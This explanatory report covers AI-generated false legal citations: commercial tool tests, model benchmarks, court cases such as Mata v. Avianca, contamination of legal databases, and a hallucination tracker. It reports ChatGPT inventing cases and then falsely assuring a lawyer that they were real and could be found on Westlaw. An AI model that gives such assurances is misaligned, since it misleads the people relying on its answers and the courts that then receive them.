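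The UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked the name of a fake case in a court's opinion to the real case published at the same citation. LexisNexis has begun to block such links.

### Testing three commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues measured how often these failures lead to a false answer. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones the tools did badly on.

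Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or the date, such as whether federal law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as the author of an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. For example, one asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

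The researchers entered the questions by hand into Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searched cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searched only a collection of practical guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they put the questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

The researchers graded each answer on whether it was correct and whether its sources supported it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal to answer. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as a hallucination because the case does not support the answer. "No" also counts as a hallucination because it is incorrect.

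Under this scheme, a single false statement makes the whole answer a hallucination, but an accurate answer that covers only part of the question still counts as correct. A second grader reached the same result for 85.4% of the answers. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when graders always agree, was 0.77.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
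| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | at most 23% | over 60% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same rate overall, but Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a complete answer. More than 40% of its complete answers were hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

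GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Westlaw's tool, which appeared to run on GPT-4, hallucinated on 33%. As a rough estimate, retrieval therefore removed about a quarter of the hallucinations in that product.

With 202 questions, chance could move each of these rates by about five to seven percentage points. The gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool is too large for chance to explain. But a third of the questions were about differences in the law between places or over time, and a tenth had a false premise. A lawyer who mostly asks routine questions would probably have seen fewer errors.

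### What the vendors had promised

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies disputed the study. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate and offered to work with the researchers on a shared test. Critics also noted that the study's first version used an imperfect method and that the researchers had limited access to the products.

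The dispute is partly about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis explained that it promised links to real sources, not perfection, and *Luther v. Locke* meets that standard. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet it by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case. Their definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs a source that supports the argument.

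The disagreement about the rate is harder to settle. The blog Legal AI World, which LLRX quotes, points out that the companies did not publish the internal data they relied on. Like the researchers, it calls for independent public tests, repeated as the products change.

The products have changed a great deal since testing ended in April 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. LLRX notes that the study did not include Protégé, which LexisNexis launched in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025. The range of 17% to 33% therefore describes early products and should not be taken as the error rate of current ones.

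### What search adds to current models

The Thai test is more recent, although it covers research systems and not commercial products. After answering 500 questions from memory, the 33 models answered them again with a search tool that returned the ten closest sections in force on the date of the decision. In a third condition, the models received the sections the court had relied on. The scores are again out of 10.

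| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.17 | 7.54 | 7.63 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.44 | 3.68 | 4.84 | 1.2 |
| Pathumma 8B | 1.71 | 1.46 | 2.70 | 2.8 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0.0 |

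Search helped 27 of the models, by 0.21 to 2.60 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most and scored as high with its own searches as with the court's sections. Claude Fable 5.1 gained little because it had already learned much of the law. Its score from memory was higher than any open-weight model's score with search.

The other six models lost between 0.08 and 0.31 points. Five seldom or never searched, and the sixth, Pathumma, searched but could not use what it found. OpenThai 2.0 Legal's base model made about three searches per question, so the extra training on Thai legal text seems to have made the model stop searching.

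Search had its clearest effect on invented sections. With the search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented almost none, even GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which had often invented them from memory. Invented sections remained a problem among the models that seldom or never searched, making up 19.2% of the citations from Qwen3-8B and 19.4% of those from OpenThai 2.0 Legal.

A model can be given the correct sections of law and still reach the wrong result. When the proprietary models received the sections the court had used, they reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. The search could not have caused the remaining errors, because the models already had the right law and applied it differently from the court.

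Gains were smaller on the German exam cases. Even supplying the cited provisions added only 2 to 6 points out of 100, and no search method added more than 4.1. For three of the seven models, no search method produced a statistically significant improvement, and Mistral Small 3.2 scored 2.5 points lower with the basic search than without search.

The wording of the provisions seems to matter. When Zubaer and colleagues gave three of the models only the names of the cited provisions, the models' scores hardly changed. But the models also received different instructions when they had passages to read, so small differences are hard to interpret.

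Several things could explain why search helped more in Thailand. The models in the Thai study could search again after reading the first results, and DeepSeek did so about 18 times per question, while the German system supplied one batch of passages. A German exam answer is also a long opinion that needs dozens of provisions. Finally, the two strongest models in the German study, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were not among the seven tested with retrieval.

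### Agents that plan their own research

An agent is a model that decides what to search for, reads the results and then chooses its next step. Repeated searching can correct a bad first query, but it also creates more opportunities for error. An agent may call the wrong tool, misread the result, lose track of what the user said earlier or stop before finding the relevant exception.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 agent set-ups on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. They combined five general models with three ways of organising an agent's work, and added three models built for legal search. A language model then checked the whole record of each run, including searches and reasoning, for 27 kinds of error.

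The best set-up, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple cycle of reasoning and searching, made at least one error in 89% of its runs. This rate is high partly because one error of any kind was enough to count, and because the researchers deliberately chose hard questions. They kept a question with a fixed answer only if each of six other models had failed it four times in a row. The models tested also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

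On average across the set-ups, 68% of correct answers to questions with a fixed answer had at least one legal error in their reasoning. A lawyer who copies that reasoning into a brief copies the error too.

Better organisation reduced how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made errors in the research process, but not how often it made errors about the law. With the simple cycle, 60% of its runs contained an error of planning, memory or tool use. With LawThinker, a framework designed for legal research, 46% did. The share of runs with an error about the law was 90% in both cases.

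Errors also tended to occur together. Agents that got a deadline wrong also got the route of appeal wrong 2.8 times as often as expected by chance. A reader who finds one procedural mistake in an agent's answer therefore has good reason to check the other procedural details.

### False quotations in a brief written with CoCounsel

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer filed two faulty briefs written with a professional research tool, Westlaw's AI platform CoCounsel. The lawyer represented John Farris, who had pleaded guilty to drug trafficking and was appealing his sentence. The judges began to suspect that AI had written the briefs when they saw the first one's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", which The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026) quotes from the opinion.

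A lawyer in a Sixth Circuit case admitted using AI to prepare two briefs. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026) reports that the briefs contained quotations that do not appear in any legal authority. The cases they cited were real, so checking that each case existed would not have caught the false quotations.

LLRX infers from the opinion that the lawyer used CoCounsel after August 2025, which would make the tool newer than the products in the commercial study. One case cannot show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the search or the writing failed.

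The court held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer, because the briefs still contained false quotations and misleading arguments. He had left the checking to his staff, and the court ruled that he or another lawyer should have supervised it. The court removed him from the case and, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), refused to pay him for his work on the appeal.

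## How false authorities have reached filings and judgments

The lawyer in *Farris* left the checking to his staff. Court opinions describe several other matters in which everyone who should have caught the false authorities missed them. The best known of these began with a lawyer who had never used ChatGPT before.

### Mata v. Avianca: from a prompt to a sanction

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel with a two-year time limit. But Avianca had been through bankruptcy, which pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to show that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit too.

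Judge P. Kevin Castel reconstructed what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Schwartz practised in New York's state courts and could not appear in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filings while Schwartz did the work. Their firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

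Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the Convention's time limit. ChatGPT gave a general discussion that agreed with him but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", which assumed that suitable cases existed. ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts of decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Castel later dismissed Mata's claim and ruled that nothing can pause the time limit, so Schwartz had been asking for decisions that supported a rule that, in the judge's view, is not the law.

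On 1 March 2023, LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury. He had read it for style and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find seven of the decisions. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz had also searched for the full text of *Varghese* and found nothing, but it is unclear whether he did so before the first filing or only before the next one. He testified that he thought a case might be unpublished or hard to access, and that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have made it up.

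The court could not find several of the cases either. In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was away. On 25 April he filed copies or excerpts, which Schwartz had compiled, of eight decisions. ChatGPT had invented six of them. LoDuca reported that he could not find the ninth, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, but gave no explanation.

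*Varghese* looks like an opinion at first glance because it has a docket number and the names of three real judges, though one of them sits on a different court of appeals. It begins as Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. It stops without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Its citation points to a page in the middle of a real opinion, *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins at 925 F.3d 1291.

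*Varghese* also cites cases that do not exist as cited, and two of these citations look like garbled versions of real ones. It cites *Zicherman* as 516 F.3d 1237, but the real Supreme Court decision of that name is at 516 U.S. 217. It cites *In re BDC 56 LLC* as 330 B.R. 466, but the real decision is at 330 F.3d 111. Both citations have the right name and volume number but the wrong reporter and page. This fits the earlier account of partial memory, although nobody has traced how ChatGPT produced these citations.

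On 4 May, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. The lawyers did not admit until 25 May that ChatGPT had generated the cases. Schwartz attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It had replied that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. His first statement suggested that he asked before filing and that the answers reassured him. In the second, he said he asked only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was false, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflict as evidence of bad faith. The screenshots show that ChatGPT's assurance was worthless, but they don't show that Schwartz filed the cases because of it.

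On 22 June 2023, Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion. He wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted their conduct soon after Avianca filed its brief in March.

### Lacey v. State Farm: research passed between firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the false citations came from another law firm. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, which withheld some documents as privileged (confidential legal communications). The court appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle the dispute over the documents.

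Lacey had lawyers at two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. According to Wilner's 2025 order in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a lawyer at Ellis George used various AI tools to generate an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates. Lawyers there turned it into a ten-page brief. They did not know that AI had produced the research, and they did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

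Wilner read the brief and was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)", so he looked up the decisions it cited to learn more. A long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products*, a 1985 California decision, strongly supported Lacey's position, but the opinion does not contain it. He could not find another case, *Booth v. Allstate*, by citation or name.

He asked the lawyers by email to check these two citations. About two hours later, they sent a new version without the invented quotation or *Booth*. An associate explained that the references had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen other AI errors.

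The corrections were also careless. The lawyers replaced the invented quotation with a real sentence from *National Steel Products*, but they kept the old pincite to page 489, and the sentence is on page 483. The original brief cited *Booth* for a claim about how "California courts" treat insurers who assert privilege. The new version kept the claim but cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision for it. The lawyers seem to have treated the argument as settled and looked only for authorities to support it.

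Wilner suggested that the resubmission was the worst part of the lawyers' conduct. He struck the briefs and refused to order the documents Lacey wanted, so she lost the dispute although she was not at fault. He also wrote that the false material had almost ended up in one of his orders. Both sides had filed their briefs at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers had no chance to answer Lacey's citations before Wilner read them.

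Lacey's lawyers pointed out that the invented citations were close to the actual law. Wilner called this a "pretty weak no-harm, no-foul defense". A judge who accepts an argument because a court has supposedly adopted it is relying on that court's judgment, but no court had issued the *Booth* decision.

### Two matters in the High Court of England and Wales

In June 2025, the High Court considered two cases together because lawyers in both had put false authorities before a court. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior judge, gave the judgment in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025).

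Frederick Ayinde challenged a London council for not giving him temporary housing while it reviewed its decision on his homelessness claim. A trainee barrister wrote the grounds for his challenge and cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *R (El Gendi) v Camden LBC*, had the citation [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin), which belongs to a case about a charity's business rates.

The barrister also misstated a statute. She wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the section says the council "may" do so. Her wording turned a power the council can choose to use into a duty that a homeless person can enforce. The section number was correct, so only someone who read the section would have noticed the error. The council's solicitor first wrote about the missing cases and raised the statute only in a second letter two weeks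 later.

Ayinde's solicitor ran a law centre, a charity that gives legal help to people with little money. The centre did not normally check citations from barristers. After the council's letters, the centre's staff asked the barrister several times for copies of the cases. She instead supplied a draft reply that called the problem "cosmetic errors". The solicitor had a paralegal send it after changing "me" and "I" to "we".

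It is not certain that AI produced these five cases. The barrister denied using it. She first said she had taken *El Gendi* from her own list of cases, then later suggested she might have read AI-generated summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp thought the barrister had either deliberately cited false cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, but the court did not decide which. Ayinde's case is therefore good evidence of how a false citation gets past a solicitor, but weaker evidence of what a language model did.

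The barrister compared the false citations to a wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. Her own example does not fit the comparison, because she admitted that the real case she said she had meant to cite concerned section 188(1), not section 188(3).

AI was clearly involved in the second matter. Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company. He researched the law himself with public AI tools, search engines and websites, and his solicitor put the results into a witness statement without checking them. A court assistant later examined 45 citations from letters to the court and the witness statements of Al-Haroun and his solicitor, and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the quoted words or were irrelevant to the application.

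Sharp called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. A barrister had also seen the documents and advised against making the application, but according to the solicitor's side he did not point out that any citations were false. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was reading the application. Sharp took this as a sign that the solicitor had not meant to deceive, because Dias was bound to notice.

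### A Georgia order that rested on invented cases

In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the trial court relied on two cases that do not exist when it refused the wife's request to reopen the case. Her husband had obtained the divorce after giving her notice only by publication, and she argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

The husband's lawyer had cited the same two cases in her response to the wife's request, and she appears to have drafted the order. American trial judges often ask one side to draft an order for them to sign. If the judge signs the draft without checking its citations, any false ones become part of the court's ruling.

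On appeal, the wife pointed out the invented cases, and the husband's lawyer did not respond. Of the 15 case citations in the lawyer's brief, 11 were invented or irrelevant to the statements they were supposed to support. The lawyer also asked for legal fees under a Georgia statute, section 9-15-14, which she said covered appeals, although Georgia's courts have held for more than thirty years that it does not. The only case she cited in support, *Johnson v. Johnson*, could not be found by name, citation or holding.

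The Court of Appeals cancelled the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. An appeals court without a transcript of the hearing normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, but the two invented cases in the order defeated that presumption. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order.

Watkins, who wrote the opinion, suspected AI. He said in a footnote that 73% of the brief's citations were bogus, which he considered consistent with a general-purpose language model. He relied on an article about research by Dahl and colleagues, which reported that such models were wrong about a court's main ruling at least 75% of the time. His suspicion may well be right, but the percentage does little to support it because, as noted earlier, error rates for randomly chosen cases do not carry over to a brief in which the model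 picks the cases.

### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

The false cases in *Shahid* apparently came from a party's lawyer, while those in two federal rulings in 2025 came from the judges' staff. The judges withdrew both rulings after litigants pointed out the errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey ruled on 30 June in a suit by investors against the company CorMedix. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the opinion's errors in a letter to the judge. The opinion contained quotations that were not in the cited decisions, and it described other courts as refusing to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. It also attributed to the defendants two statements that nobody had alleged they made, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".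 A suit of this kind can depend on exactly what a company told its investors, so an invented quotation may affect the result as much as an invented precedent.

Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. Fox News reports that he wrote that his chambers already prohibited this and that the draft "was released in error – human error". The draft had not gone through the review that should have caught the problem.

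In the other ruling, on 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, News From The States reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law and references to people who were not in the case among the errors in the two judges' orders. Grassley mentions no misquoted statute in his letter to Neals, so that error was probably in Wingate's order blocking the law.

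In reply to questions from the Senate, Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information about the case. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several reviews, including a software check of citations, but this one reached the public docket before those reviews. Wingate had earlier blamed "clerical errors", according to PYMNTS, but in his reply he called the release a "lapse in human oversight".

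The judges themselves gave both explanations, which describe one failure in the research and another in the release of an unfinished draft. Wingate has since required a second independent review and a printed copy of every cited case with each final draft. Neals has put his ban on AI in writing and added levels of review.

### Why the checks failed

In all of these matters, someone passed the text on without checking it, and someone outside that group noticed the errors.

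| Matter | Origin of the false text | Passed on unchecked by | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | ChatGPT, used by a lawyer | the colleague who signed | the opponent's lawyers |
| *Lacey* | AI tools, used by a lawyer | a second law firm | the special master |
| *Ayinde* | a barrister, AI use denied | the law centre | the opponent's solicitor |
| *Al-Haroun* | AI and web research by the client | his solicitor | the court |
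| *Shahid* | apparently the husband's lawyer | the trial judge | the wife |
| *CorMedix* | ChatGPT, used by an intern | the judge's chambers | the defendants' lawyers |
| Mississippi order | Perplexity, used by a law clerk | the judge's chambers | litigants |

Delegation is the most consistent cause. Legal work has always relied on it, and LoDuca's trust in a colleague of 25 years was not unusual. But each person in the chain could believe that someone else had read the cases. The K&L Gates lawyers presumably assumed that Ellis George had done so, and the law centre relied on its barrister. Delegation can also hide where the text came from. Schwartz could see that the cases came from ChatGPT, but LoDuca saw only a finished filing on his firm's paper.

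Fluent text makes this worse, because people often judge unfamiliar research by how professional it looks. Schwartz said that the invented cases had convincing captions, judges from the right courts and detailed facts. Before language models, a writer who supplied all of these details had usually read the case. A model can invent them, so they are no longer evidence that anyone did the research. LoDuca's reading for style could not have exposed the problem, because language models are very good at style.

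Time pressure only partly explains these failures. The law centre was overstretched, and the trainee barrister said that she had been extremely busy, but the centre had two months between the council's first letter and the hearing about costs. Schwartz had asked for and received an extra month to write his response. Lack of access is not a good explanation either, because Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation, and the barrister could have searched the National Archives' free collection of judgments.

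Asking the same model about a case it had cited could not replace a search. ChatGPT had invented *Varghese*, so its later answer about the case added no independent evidence. GPT-3.5 accepted most of the invented cases that Dahl and colleagues showed it.

In several matters, the lawyers got a warning and explained it away. When Schwartz could not find *Varghese*, he decided it must be somewhere else. The lawyers in *Lacey* took Wilner's question as a request to fix two citations, and the law centre accepted that its five missing cases were errors of form. Each treated a failed lookup as a fault in the citation or the database. That explanation is often correct, because real citations contain typing errors and free databases have gaps, but it becomes unreasonable when several cases in one document are missing or when nobody can produce the full text of even one.

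A check can also be too narrow. In *Concord v. Anthropic* (2025), in which music publishers sued the AI company over song lyrics, an expert witness for Anthropic relied on a real article in a statistics journal. One of the company's lawyers gave its model Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. The citation had the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers' manual check did not catch this. Because the link led to the real article, a checker had to compare the title or authors on the page with those in the citation to find the error.

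Opponents found many of these errors, but a court cannot count on them to do so. In a Mississippi contract case in June 2026, both sides cited cases that do not exist.

### False citations inside legal databases

A judge who explains why a citation is false usually has to repeat it. The invented case then appears by name in a real opinion, which legal databases index in full. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his decision with a watermark warning against citing it, but Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded it as ordinary text.

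Rulings and reports that name invented cases make a quick search less reliable. After the first judge had ruled, the trainee barrister's solicitors searched the internet for her five cases and found the citations only in that ruling and in reports about it. A search for *El Gendi* now returns results, and a person or program that counts any result as confirmation would conclude that the case exists. The checker has to find the opinion itself, not just a document that mentions it.

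Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked an invented case to the real one at the same citation. According to the UNC Law Library, both services now try to prevent this. Westlaw places a note near the top of an affected opinion, usually within a day or two, and removes the links from the suspect citations. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a notice with a pink warning triangle. It also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the case, name, quotation or holding was invented.

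On 5 June 2026, Lexis had its older warning on 889 opinions and Westlaw had its warning on 797. The difference may come from what each service collects as well as how it identifies false citations.

Westlaw's note attributes the citations to "a party or counsel" and says they are "not attributable to the Court". That is accurate for an opinion like Castel's, which exposes citations that someone else invented. It would be wrong for the trial court's order in *Shahid* or the withdrawn CorMedix opinion, where the judge relied on the false material. Those two documents are also more dangerous, because they contain no warning that the material is false.

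Withdrawing a faulty opinion removes the danger it poses, but it also removes part of the record. The docket entry for Neals's original opinion now contains only a reference to a later order, and his replacement opinion of 19 August does not mention the first one. Grassley asked him to restore the original for transparency. A copy survives because the defendants had attached it to their letter listing the errors.

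So far, *Varghese* has not spread through the case law. By June 2026, courts had cited Castel's decision more than 250 times, but only one other court had cited *Varghese* itself, according to the UNC Law Library. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited it as an example of the problem in a decision that disciplined a lawyer. But because *Varghese* is probably the most famous invented case in the world, its record is little guide to what happens to an obscure citation in an order that nobody has challenged. If the wife in *Shahid* had not appealed, the order against her would have stood, with both invented cases in it.

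Even people who know a case is false can copy it by accident. The lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage listed three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities. They noticed the mistake and corrected it promptly.

Language models may learn from these documents too. Opinions, articles and news reports about *Mata* repeat the name *Varghese* and its citation, and models memorise text that appears often in their training data. Most of these texts also state that the case is fake, so a model may learn that as well. If an invented case appears only in a few filings that nobody has flagged, the training data would not include that correction.

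Errors about real decisions can spread in the same way. The appendix to Sharp's judgment, which summarises *Mata* as a warning to English lawyers, gives the penalty as $5,000 for each of the two lawyers and another $5,000 for the firm, but Castel imposed $5,000 in total. A lawyer who takes the figure from the English judgment will cite a real and authoritative source for something false, and no database warning covers such an error.

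## How many cases have been found, who filed them, and what the count leaves out

By late November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had listed 2,334 court decisions that involve hallucinated material in his AI Hallucination Cases database. Courts, journalists and researchers regularly cite it to describe the size of the problem. It is a good record of the errors courts have noticed, but a much weaker guide to how often legal text written with AI is wrong.

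### What qualifies for the database

Charlotin started the list in April 2025, after noticing while teaching that there was little data on hallucinations in law. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. According to the database's page, the decision must discuss AI use in more than a passing reference, and the court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, but Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions with alleged but unconfirmed AI use, which he calls a judgment call. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, for example, the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's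 checking software found at least two.

For each decision, he records who used AI, which tool they used, what kind of error it made and how the court responded. A brief counts as one entry whether it contains one invented case or twenty. One person can also account for several entries, as did a family lawyer whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days.

The most common entry in the column for the AI tool is "Implied", which appears to mean that the decision names no tool and that AI use was inferred from the errors. In *Suday v. Suday*, a Texas appeals court could find almost none of the cases cited in a self-represented litigant's brief and suggested that an AI tool was responsible.

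It is usually reasonable to infer that an invented case came from a language model, because such cases were rare before language models, but the inference can be wrong. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief in *State v. Smith*. The lawyer denied using generative AI for that part of the brief, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence still listed generative AI as the system involved.

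### Growth, and a possible decline

The totals in the table come, in order, from MPR News (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), the legal data company Vaquill (2026), and Robert.

| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
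| July 2025 | 206 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 3 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3 |

About 90% of the decisions listed by the end of 2025 dated from that year. In 2026, new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter.

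Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 1,390 of the 2,334 cases are from 2026 and 944 are older. The database had 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he must have added about 230 older decisions since then, an increase of a third. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filings they discuss, so a drop in autumn partly reflects what people filed in spring and summer.

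### Countries, filers, errors and tools

When Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of its 2,184 entries (68%) were from the United States. The rest came from dozens of countries. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because information about US courts is easier to get, so the figure does not show that Americans make more of these errors than others.

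The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for the United Kingdom. He knew of two or three cases in February 2025, and his list had 100 entries by October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The entries include suspected and disputed cases, and nearly a quarter come from employment tribunals. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. That count also includes other problems with AI, such as a police officer's use of Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

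Self-represented litigants account for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Most of the others involve experts, judges or prosecutors. In Lee's list, 64% of entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, 18% concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers.

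Most of the recorded cases involve invented authorities. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin listed for 9 to 23 January 2026, 47 involved at least one. Seventeen involved a misrepresented source, ten a false quotation and two an overruled case, and many had more than one kind of error. Burton, in *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 American entries up to October 2025. Invented cases are much easier to detect than misrepresented ones, so these figures probably reflect detection as much as what models get wrong.

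Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 name ChatGPT or a GPT model and 14 name Anthropic's Claude, while roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. These figures can't show which tool makes errors most often without data on how many lawyers use each one.

### Which lawyers get caught

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, downloaded the American entries on 9 October 2025 and kept those that involved a lawyer or paralegal. After she removed a duplicate and two cases that turned out to involve self-represented litigants, 114 remained. She read the court orders to identify which side had filed the errors and which firm was responsible, then looked up each firm's size. In some cases she had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example because the firm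 had no website.

The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies and family cases. Some cases involved several firms, which brought the total to 129 firms and government offices:

| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
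| Government | 2 | 2% |

Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical case involves a solo or small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. The evidence for ChatGPT is thin, since the tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

The figures cover only lawyers who got caught, so they do not show that lawyers in small firms are more likely to make these errors. Pfefferkorn says small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, but does not compare her sample with the profession as a whole. If 90% of the firms that go to court have 25 lawyers or fewer, those firms would be expected to account for 90% of the cases even if firm size made no difference. Plaintiffs' lawyers may also be caught more often because their opponents have more staff to check citations. There are still good reasons to think that small firms are at greater risk. Pfefferkorn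 points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, and the firm in *Mata* had only limited access to federal cases.

### Why the count can rise when the error rate does not

The number of listed decisions depends on four things:

listed decisions = filings written with AI × share with a false authority × share of those noticed × share of noticed ones that reach the database

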